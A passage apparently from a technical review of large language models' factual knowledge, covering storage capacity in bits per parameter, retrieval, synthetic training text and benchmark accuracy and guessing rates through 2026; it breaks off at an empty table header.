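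Newer results show that rare facts remain harder, though size still helps. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that accuracy across 93 open models rises linearly with the logarithm of size, but by only about 2 points per tenfold increase for the most obscure facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the expected facts about the least popular group and 39% for the most popular, but its statements about the least popular group were almost as accurate (76% correct, compared with 79%).

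Further training can also raise accuracy at a fixed size. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) trained six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters by rewarding reasoning that agreed with a body of text. Accuracy on the least popular quarter of PopQA rose by 7 points on average, more than the 4 points that separated the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model from davinci-003 on a similar set of questions. Accuracy on the most popular quarter rose by about 12 points, so the gap between rare and popular facts widened.

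### Looking the fact up instead

Kandpal and colleagues considered retrieval more promising than size. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the question, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose greatly, most of all for rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as the human annotators had. A real search engine does not always find the right paragraph, but the models also improved when given three paragraphs retrieved by BM25, a standard search method that matches words. They scored higher than without retrieval at every level of rarity, and again gained most on rare facts.

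On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever outperformed davinci-003 without one. Over the whole test, retrieval corrected davinci-003 on 17% of the questions but led it to a wrong answer on another 10% that it had got right without retrieval. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for only 14% of the questions that retrieval made it get wrong. The researchers therefore had models search only when the subject was below a certain popularity. The best system of this kind scored 46.5%, about 5 points more than any system that always or never searched.

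*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) refines this rule by adding how common the kind of fact is. Large models could often recall a rare kind of fact about a famous entity, or a common kind of fact about an obscure one. When the entity and the kind of fact were both rare, even GPT models struggled, and retrieval generally helped models of every size.

Retrievers have trouble with rare entities too. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), retrievers that compare meanings using a neural network work mainly for common entities and do far worse than BM25 on simple questions about particular entities. A model can also search successfully but not read what it finds. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which tested models on facts that change over time, search raised accuracy among attempted answers by 27 points for Qwen3-8B and 42 points for gpt-oss-120b. But when open models answered sports questions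 from previews in the search results, 20% of the answers were out of date, compared with 2% when they cited a page they had opened.

OpenAI's tests of its 2025 models show more directly how browsing affects fabrication. One of the tests, FActScore, has a model write biographies and checks the individual claims. Without browsing, the error rate was 24.2% for the reasoning model o3 and 3.7% for the newer gpt-5-thinking. With browsing, the rates fell by about three quarters, to 5.7% and 1.0%. Even with browsing, o3 made more errors than gpt-5-thinking did without it.

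## How much factual knowledge a model of a given size can hold

The quintillion-parameter estimate came from extending a line through test scores. Researchers can also measure storage directly by training small models on invented facts and calculating how much of that information each model learned. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that a thoroughly trained model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold tens of billions of facts.

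### Measuring storage in bits

Picking one of *D* equally likely options takes log₂ *D* bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They drew almost all of these at random, so a model could not work them out. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it contains 16 bits, and a whole biography without the name contains 47.6 bits.

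A model that has learned nothing about someone's birth date spreads its probability evenly over all 67,200 dates. If it gives the right date a probability *p*, it has stored

$$\text{bits stored} = \log_2 D - \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

A model that gives the right date a probability of 1 has stored all 16 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half has stored 15. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for all the people, including their names, and divided by the number of parameters. For models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the result peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3, whatever the model's depth or width. Reaching this peak required 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

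Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits, or 11 per token. As they added sequences, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as its capacity. Their figure is probably higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's partly because they counted everything a model stored about the random text, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts and not what the model learned about the sentences around them.

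Models usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but most of those bits do not hold facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters to 8 bits after training, the models lost almost no capacity, though at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, which raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter on random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found between 0.72 and about 2.2 bits per parameter in tiny models, depending on how many facts they had to learn. The figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of about five, but several of these studies and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) find that capacity grows in proportion to the number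 of parameters.

### What a trillion parameters could hold

Suppose a fact takes 30 bits, enough to pick one name out of a billion. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 2 trillion bits, or about 67 billion facts. At 1 bit per parameter, it can store about 33 billion. A model with a quintillion parameters, at 2 bits each, could store about eight million facts about every person alive.

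Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, made a similar estimate using real facts. They trained models on records of Chinese companies and on statements from Wikidata, such as that SpaceX's CEO is Elon Musk. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts for which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly. Capacity again rose linearly with model size. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and 100 passes through the facts to store all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion statements.

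That is about 67 parameters per fact, compared with 30 in the example above at 100 exposures. The 95% requirement may explain some of the difference, and real facts may also need more than 30 bits each. This is a long extrapolation, since a trillion parameters is over 3,000 times the size of the largest model they trained. But a line fitted to their small models trained on company records correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

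Lu and colleagues concluded that storing all public facts in a model is almost implausible in ordinary pre-training, partly because Wikidata contains only some of them. But models with over a trillion parameters now exist, and the largest open model that Li tested in 2026 has 1.6 trillion. Recent frontier models also appear to store most of the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested them on. Showing a model every obscure fact 100 times is harder than building a model with a trillion parameters.

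### Room alone is not enough

The capacity figures come from models trained on each fact 100 to 1,000 times, whereas the BLOOM models used for the quintillion estimate probably encountered many rare facts only a few times. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models trained for fewer than about 35 passes over the data memorized almost no facts reliably, and capacity kept growing until about 1,000 passes.

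Larger models need less repetition to memorize text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* found that they memorize a sequence of a given frequency earlier in training than smaller models do. The BLOOM line may therefore mostly reflect how slowly the need for repetition falls as models grow, which would explain why it implies a model so much larger than storing the facts requires.

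Rare facts need repetition because each mention changes the parameters only slightly, and the text that follows changes them again. Badhe and colleagues explain that the average push towards a fact is proportional to how often it appears, and that updates from more common material often overwrite what the model learned from a rare mention. Lu and colleagues trained a model only on who wrote which books, and it learned 76% of these facts. After further training on the longitudes of companies, it could not name any of the books' authors correctly. Real pre-training mixes its subjects, so the loss should be less complete, but a fact that appears only early in training may still be lost.

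A model also retains fewer facts when much of its training text covers other facts that rarely repeat. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies that each appeared 100 times, mixed with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The model's capacity for the repeated biographies fell by a factor of about 20. In the trillion-parameter example, that would cut the number of facts from 33 billion to under 2 billion. Repeating the biographies 1,000 times instead of 100 restored most of the lost capacity. Capacity did not fall when the extra text kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people.

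Developers can reduce this competition. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker before each useful biography, much as a web address could identify a Wikipedia article, capacity fell by only half. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work in which removing some training data helped models use their limited capacity better.

Models also store related facts inefficiently. Lu and colleagues trained one model to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from the representative. Learning both directions took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. Training on language tasks, such as judging whether a product review was positive, left less room for facts. A real model has to store grammar, code and much else, so it can't use its whole capacity for facts.

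### A test of obscure facts on 93 open models

Li tested whether knowledge also grows with size in models trained on real text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, 200 in each. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions using six models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question's tier depends on the least capable model that answered it correctly, and the hardest tier contains questions that none of the six did.

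Li then compared 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged in size from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With 89 ambiguous questions removed, average accuracy rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.910). Five of the six sorting models were among the 93, which could have inflated the fit, but predicting each model from the other 92 gave almost the same result (R² = 0.907).

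Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Across 41 such models, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number used per token accounted for only 41%. This agrees with a controlled test by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a mixture-of-experts model used less than a tenth of its parameters per token, yet an ordinary model could store only 1.3 times as much per parameter. A mixture of experts can therefore store nearly as many facts as an ordinary model of the same total size, with much less computation per token.

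Newer models do not seem to know more rare facts than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, ability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, according to one estimate called the Densing Law. If factual knowledge improved at that rate, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). This interval does not rule out a rise of about 4 points a year.

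According to Li, a model can learn more efficient ways to reason but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as a founding year, in full. How often the training text states the fact seems to matter too. Text about a famous bridge, for example, often repeats its name but seldom mentions the year it opened. For the most prominent institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the least prominent, the figures were 30% and 26%.

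### Why S-shaped curves add up to a straight line

Accuracy within a single tier follows an S-shaped curve. Small models know almost none of the facts, accuracy climbs over a certain range of sizes, and then it levels off. Li describes tier *i* with the formula

$$T_i(N) = \frac{L_i}{1 + e^{-k_i(\log N - m_i)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *L_i* is the accuracy at which the curve levels off, *k_i* sets its steepness and *m_i* is its midpoint on the logarithmic scale. Harder tiers have midpoints at larger model sizes, so as one curve flattens, the next starts to rise.

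Suppose seven such curves, one for each tier, have midpoints a factor of ten apart, and each rises from 12% to 88% between a tenth of its midpoint size and ten times that size. A model at the smallest midpoint size averages 9% across the seven tiers. Successive tenfold increases in size raise the average to 22%, 36%, 50%, 64%, 78% and 91%. Each step adds 13 or 14 points, even though no single tier follows a straight line.

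The straight line in Li's results partly reflects how the test was built. Li gave all seven tiers equal weight and separated the lower ones using models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, which are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The line is good evidence that larger models know more, but it can't be used to predict how accuracy on one group of facts will grow. In the fourth tier, accuracy rose by 30 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 2 points in the hardest. If the hardest tier is still at the flat start of its curve, its accuracy will rise faster at larger sizes, and extending its present slope would overestimate the model size needed to reach a given accuracy.

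On the hardest tier, the median model scored about 8% and the best models 22% to 28%. An earlier version of Li's paper reported scores near zero because it subtracted points for wrong answers, which cancelled out the right ones. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, and nine of the questions were too easy. Models differed more on the sixth tier. GPT-5.5 scored 67%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the test, scored 17%, or 46% when it reasoned first.

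Li also used the line to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. Li first estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, according to the introduction to *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. That check, by the LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li's revised estimate, without the penalty, is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

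Without the penalty, declining to answer counts the same as not having the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but on the fifth tier Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. It may have stored just as many facts but answered less often. Guessing rates on the three hardest tiers ranged from 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5. How often a model makes up an answer therefore depends on much more than how many facts it has stored.

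### Teaching rare facts to a small model

At 2 bits per parameter and 30 bits per fact, Llama 3.1 8B has room for about 500 million facts, but its base version answers only 7% of SimpleQA correctly. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) raised its score by training it on text that a model wrote from documents. The model read a document, proposed ways of studying it, such as making a timeline or quizzing itself, and wrote new text using each one.

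Their main test used the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia page as a source. They generated about 4 billion words from those pages with each rewriting method.

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 7.4 |
| Training on the original pages, repeated | 15.9 |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Training on Active Reading text | 66.3 |
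| Base model with the page in the prompt | 65.9 |

After Active Reading, the model did as well from memory as the base model did when given the relevant page. The generated questions and answers contained slightly more of the test answers than the Active Reading text did, so coverage does not explain why Active Reading worked better. Lin and colleagues think that variety does. Allen-Zhu and Li's results support this. Models trained on one fixed wording of each invented person's biography could recite it but answered almost no questions about it. Models trained on many wordings could also answer questions, and the rewriting did not reduce how much knowledge they could hold.

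Yang, Band and colleagues had earlier tried a related method in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), using 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and ideas in each text and wrote passages about how they were connected, producing 455 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on these passages raised its closed-book score on multiple-choice questions about the texts from 39% to 56%. This improvement was 80% as large as the one from letting the model consult the texts. Simply rephrasing the texts soon stopped helping, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also reports.

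The 66% score overstates what a general-purpose model could achieve this way, because the researchers knew which pages contained the answers. Those pages make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Recall fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other pages. They recovered the lost accuracy by letting each training step change the parameters more and by mixing in a much larger amount of ordinary pre-training text.

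Applying the method to all six million Wikipedia articles generated a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, scored 23.5% on the whole of SimpleQA, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B (17.1%) and close to DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%), which has 671 billion parameters. But training took 8 trillion tokens (four passes over this text and an equal amount of ordinary text), more than half as many as Llama 3.1 8B was originally trained on. WikiExpert-8B gained only 2 points on Natural Questions and 4 on TriviaQA, and stayed well behind Llama 3.1 405B on both.

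Li's flat trend means that models of a fixed size have not been learning more rare facts, but these results show that developers have not yet reached a storage limit at 8 billion parameters, since a model of that size can learn many more than it normally does. Size still helps even with better training text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Active Reading on the SimpleQA pages scored 77%, 11 points more than the 8-billion-parameter model.

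Lin and colleagues measured accuracy, but not how often the models declined to answer. Some of the weaker versions they trained still gave plausible wrong answers. When asked who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year according to the document it was trained on.

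## Scores on short factual questions, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and newer models answer a much larger share of obscure questions correctly. Researchers now track this progress mainly with two other closed-book tests. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned and shortened version of SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis runs, uses expert-level questions and deducts points for wrong answers.

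### Cleaning up SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut OpenAI's 4,326 questions to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found many near-duplicates. For example, 119 questions were about when particular Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that had learned one list of towns could gain up to 2.7 points. After each step, they recorded the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, using the same formula as Wei and colleagues.

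| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove sources that restrict AI companies' use of their text | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
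| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because sources conflicted, whereas Wei and colleagues had estimated that only about 3% of SimpleQA was faulty. Both figures can be right, because when Haas and colleagues chose which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Good models tend to be marked wrong on questions whose official answer is wrong, so selecting hard questions also selects faulty ones. Removing the faults and accepting a range of values raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 4 points, so some of its apparent errors had been errors in the test.

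The preference for hard questions also lowers the scores of the three models that the researchers used to find them. Comparing GPT-4o with a 2026 model on SimpleQA Verified would therefore exaggerate the progress between them. This problem is absent or much smaller in comparisons among later models.

Haas and colleagues also revised the automatic grader. They had it grade the same responses ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Many were near misses on numbers. For example, one model worked out that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars per hour by 1913, but the official answer was 200. The new version gives an acceptable range for each number, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.

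### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A language-model agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded ambiguous ones. The team also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Examples include which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop" and which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

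The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to decline than to be wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the heating value of a fuel is 24.8 and the model gives 25, the answer is partly correct. With *c* correct and *w* wrong answers to *N* questions, the main score is

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - w}{N}$$

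A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining or answering partly correctly earns nothing. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A weakness of this scoring, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that declined every question would score zero. At launch, that would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models, because only three scored above zero.

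Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models have lower net scores on version 1.1 than on the first version, and the company warns against comparing the two directly.

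### Higher accuracy or more attempts?

OpenAI's o3 scored 49% on the original SimpleQA in April 2025. Google reported 54.5% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in November 2025, 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Little of Gemini 3 Pro's gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro can come from attempting more questions, which can raise accuracy even if a model knows nothing new. The F-score is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts. If the 54.5% accuracy and the F-score of 55.6 come from similar runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted about 96% of the questions. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had answered the remaining 4% and got them all right, that would account for less than a quarter of the gain. The gain is also too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for a score near 70% on 1,000 questions is about 3 points either way.

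Other models' scores depend heavily on how often they decline to answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI describes its independent runs of the test. When it asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Sonnet 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 36%, even if it had stored all the facts.

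In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. It chose this wording after trying nine versions, as well as the bare question, on 12 models. The models it retested had declined 15% of the questions on average, and they declined fewer than 1% with the new instruction. Accuracy is now a better measure of what a model can produce, though it includes more lucky guesses. But nearly every question a model fails now becomes a wrong answer, so Epoch AI's newer scores are almost no guide to how often a model makes things up when it hasn't been told to guess.

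AA-Omniscience gives models the opposite instruction and records their wrong answers. The table shows some leading models in rough order of release, plus the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for comparison. All rows except the last come from the first edition. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, except for the net scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5.2. The guessing rate for Fable 5.2 is also calculated.

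| Model | Correct (%) | Guessing rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 48 | 31 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 88 | 40 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 22 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 72.6 | 24 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79 | 57 | 12 | 67 |

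xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy when the test launched. Ten months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 held the record. When it didn't answer correctly, Fable 5.1 was more likely than Grok 4 to have guessed. It still gave wrong answers to 24% of all questions, compared with Grok 4's 39%, entirely because it answered far more questions correctly. At Grok 4's guessing rate, it would have given wrong answers to 21%.

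Among the Claude 3 models, by contrast, accuracy and wrong answers had risen together, because the largest model guessed more often and its accuracy was still low enough to leave room for more wrong answers. A model that answers 67% of questions correctly can get at most 33% wrong, even if it never declines to answer.

Fable 5.1's new accuracy record is weak evidence that it knows more than Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had a higher guessing rate than its predecessor. Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points. The result would be the same if Fable 5.1 knew nothing new but answered another 3.6% of the questions and got half of them right. It may well have learned some new facts, but these scores can't show it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar pattern for another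 Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8 but had a guessing rate 14 points higher.

### Whether accuracy has levelled off

Accuracy rose by less than 2 points over the summer of 2026, but it was probably not nearing a ceiling. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 79% on an edition from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that most models could already answer. That is about 12 points above Fable 5.1's score. The corrections to faulty questions may have helped, but they probably don't explain a gain of this size, because most models' net scores fell with the change of edition.

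Faulty questions would eventually limit scores, but not at this level. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would still score about 97%. Faulty questions matter more when comparing similar scores. Chance alone gives a score of 79% on 3,000 questions a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so it is hard to say whether Fable 5.2's three highest effort settings, which scored 77%, 78% and 79%, differ in accuracy.

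Changing the model that grades the answers can also move scores by more than some new models do. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 on AA-Omniscience in June, but the company's September figures for the same model work out at about 43. The company replaced the grader between those dates and announced the change in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It described the effect on its overall ratings as small, with most models moving by less than a point. But if the new grader caused the 3-point change on AA-Omniscience, its effect there was larger than the accuracy gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

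The Fable scores also include answers from more than one model, because Anthropic's safety system passes flagged requests to another Claude model. On AA-Omniscience, it sent 9% of Fable 5's questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which has a lower net score on the test. Fable 5 might therefore have scored slightly higher if it had answered every question itself.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on the same test

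Artificial Analysis publishes Fable 5.2's accuracy (79%) and net score (67), and the other measures follow from these. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so

$$\text{wrong-answer share} = 79\% - 67\% = 12\%$$

The model failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, which gives

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{12}{21} \approx 57\%$$

It declined or gave a partly correct answer to the other 9%. Because the published figures are rounded, the guessing rate could be from 51% to 63%. Even the top of that range is below Fable 5.1's 72.6%, though the two rates come from different sets of questions.

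Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest guessing rates on version 1.1, at 4%. Each therefore gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. They also give fewer right answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so neither Gemini 4 model can have a net score above 64. With a guessing rate of 4%, that means an accuracy of at most about 66%.

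Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini 4 Argon answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would get 1.6% wrong, for a net score of about 58, well behind Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer instead of 1, Gemini 4 Argon would score about 57 and Fable 5.2 would score 55. The two would tie at a penalty of about 1.8 points. A lawyer who has to check every citation may prefer the model that answers more questions correctly, while someone who will act on an answer without checking it has reason to prefer the one that declines more often.

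A low guessing rate is not always a good target. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the guessing rate counts for 5%. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. The test adds 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points to its index. If the model correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the test adds 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 points. The model is more useful and has made no new errors, but its index falls because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

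The same arithmetic affects comparisons between models. If Fable 5.1 had given as many wrong answers as Fable 5, its higher accuracy would still have raised the guessing rate from 63.6% to about 67%. The wrong-answer share isn't affected this way, so it is the safer measure of how much a model makes up.

### Size raises accuracy but does not set the guessing rate

Scores can be compared directly with model size only for open-weight models, because their developers publish the number of parameters. In their launch results, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to be more accurate, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 at the top. But Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the Kimi K2 models, which have more than twice as many parameters. It answered fewer questions correctly, but its guessing rate of 51% was one of the lowest among the models tested.

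The lowest rates of made-up answers have often come from very small models, which know few of the answers and decline almost every question. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at 1% on a later ranking for the first edition. LFM3-1.7B ranks just behind the Gemini 4 models on version 1.1.

Larger models do not necessarily have higher guessing rates, however. Gemini 4, whose size is unpublished, shares the bottom of the ranking with models of under two billion parameters, though it scores far better on other tests. Guessing rates can also differ widely between models with similar accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b were about equally accurate at launch, but Haiku guessed much less. Successive models from one company can differ just as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

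Artificial Analysis observed a strong relationship between size and accuracy in open models, and inferred from Fable 5's accuracy that it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. That is a reasonable guess, but it is not evidence that size caused the rise in accuracy among closed models, because the size was itself inferred from the accuracy.

One closed model, Grok 4, has a disclosed size, which Musk has put at 3 trillion parameters. This allows a rough check of whether size explains the rise in accuracy. From Grok 4 to Fable 5.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 28 points. Li found that accuracy on a different test rose by 16 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a 28-point rise would require a model about 56 times as large as Grok 4, with nearly 170 trillion parameters. At 30 points per tenfold increase, the rate Li found for moderately obscure questions,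 it would require about 26 trillion. Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 was 4.7 trillion. The rate on AA-Omniscience may be different, but it would have to be very high for size to explain the whole rise. Better training text and better recall probably account for part of it.

### Leaked questions and well-documented facts

Some of the rise could come from models being trained on the test. The SimpleQA questions and answers have been public since 2024, and Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on them. A developer could also raise a model's score without using the questions, by training it on text generated from the test's source pages, as Lin and colleagues did. Such a score would be weak evidence of how well the model knew other obscure facts.

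Keeping test questions private partly guards against models having trained on them. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps a hidden set of questions for its FACTS tests, one of which covers closed-book facts, and Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of its AA-Omniscience questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience 1.1 were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

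This agreement is weak evidence against leaks, because the models had finished training before the new public sample appeared and could not have learned from it. Artificial Analysis made the comparison when it launched version 1.1, and it had already removed the questions published with the first edition. The comparison does show that the public sample is representative. It will become more useful later, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones will probably have trained on the public ones.

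The age of a model's training text matters less. A model can't know about events that happened after it was trained, but fewer than 2% of the questions in the first edition of AA-Omniscience concerned facts that first became available in 2025. Newer text could therefore have added at most about 2 points to later models' scores on that edition.

More importantly, neither test covers the rarest facts. Haas and colleagues found that established encyclopedias dominate the sources of SimpleQA Verified. They had also removed 809 questions because the source websites restrict how AI companies may use their text, so the remaining facts come disproportionately from pages that developers can freely use for training. Other websites often copy even an obscure birthday from an encyclopedia, whereas the birthday of someone who appears only in a local newspaper may occur once in the training text or not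 at all.

AA-Omniscience uses published professional sources and selects questions for difficulty, not rarity. Most people may not know a particular point of contract law, but it may appear in hundreds of textbooks and court judgments. A model can also work out some of the answers, which it could not do with a birthday. For example, a model that knows the anatomy could answer the question about how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men by counting them.

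A model can therefore score well on these tests and still have poor recall of rarer facts. Li found such poor recall on the hardest tier of questions.

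## What thinking before answering does to recall and to guessing

A model can answer wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it, and accuracy scores don't distinguish the two. This matters for reasoning models because writing out a chain of thought could help a model recall a stored fact but can't supply a missing one. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a moderate amount of thinking helps models recall stored facts, while longer thinking mostly leads them to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

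### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers at Google and the Technion tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To check whether a model had stored this fact, the researchers gave it the paragraph up to the word "bassist" and had it continue. They also ran a version that ended the paragraph with a question about the bassist's name. They turned thinking off for these tests so a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

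In the recall test, models answered four questions about the same fact without seeing the paragraph, both with and without thinking. Two questions asked for the bassist, in different wordings. The other two were reverse questions, which asked what band Paterson had formed with three members of an earlier band, Friends Again.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its answers were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of the two storage tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four recall questions. The calculation leaves out refusals and partly correct answers, which were rare, so the study measures what models can produce, not how often they decline to answer.

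The table divides the facts by outcome for seven of the models. It leaves out the 1% or fewer that a model recalled with thinking despite failing the storage tests. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Recalled without thinking (%) | Recalled only with thinking (%) | Stored, not recalled (%) | Not stored (%) | Not recalled, of stored facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
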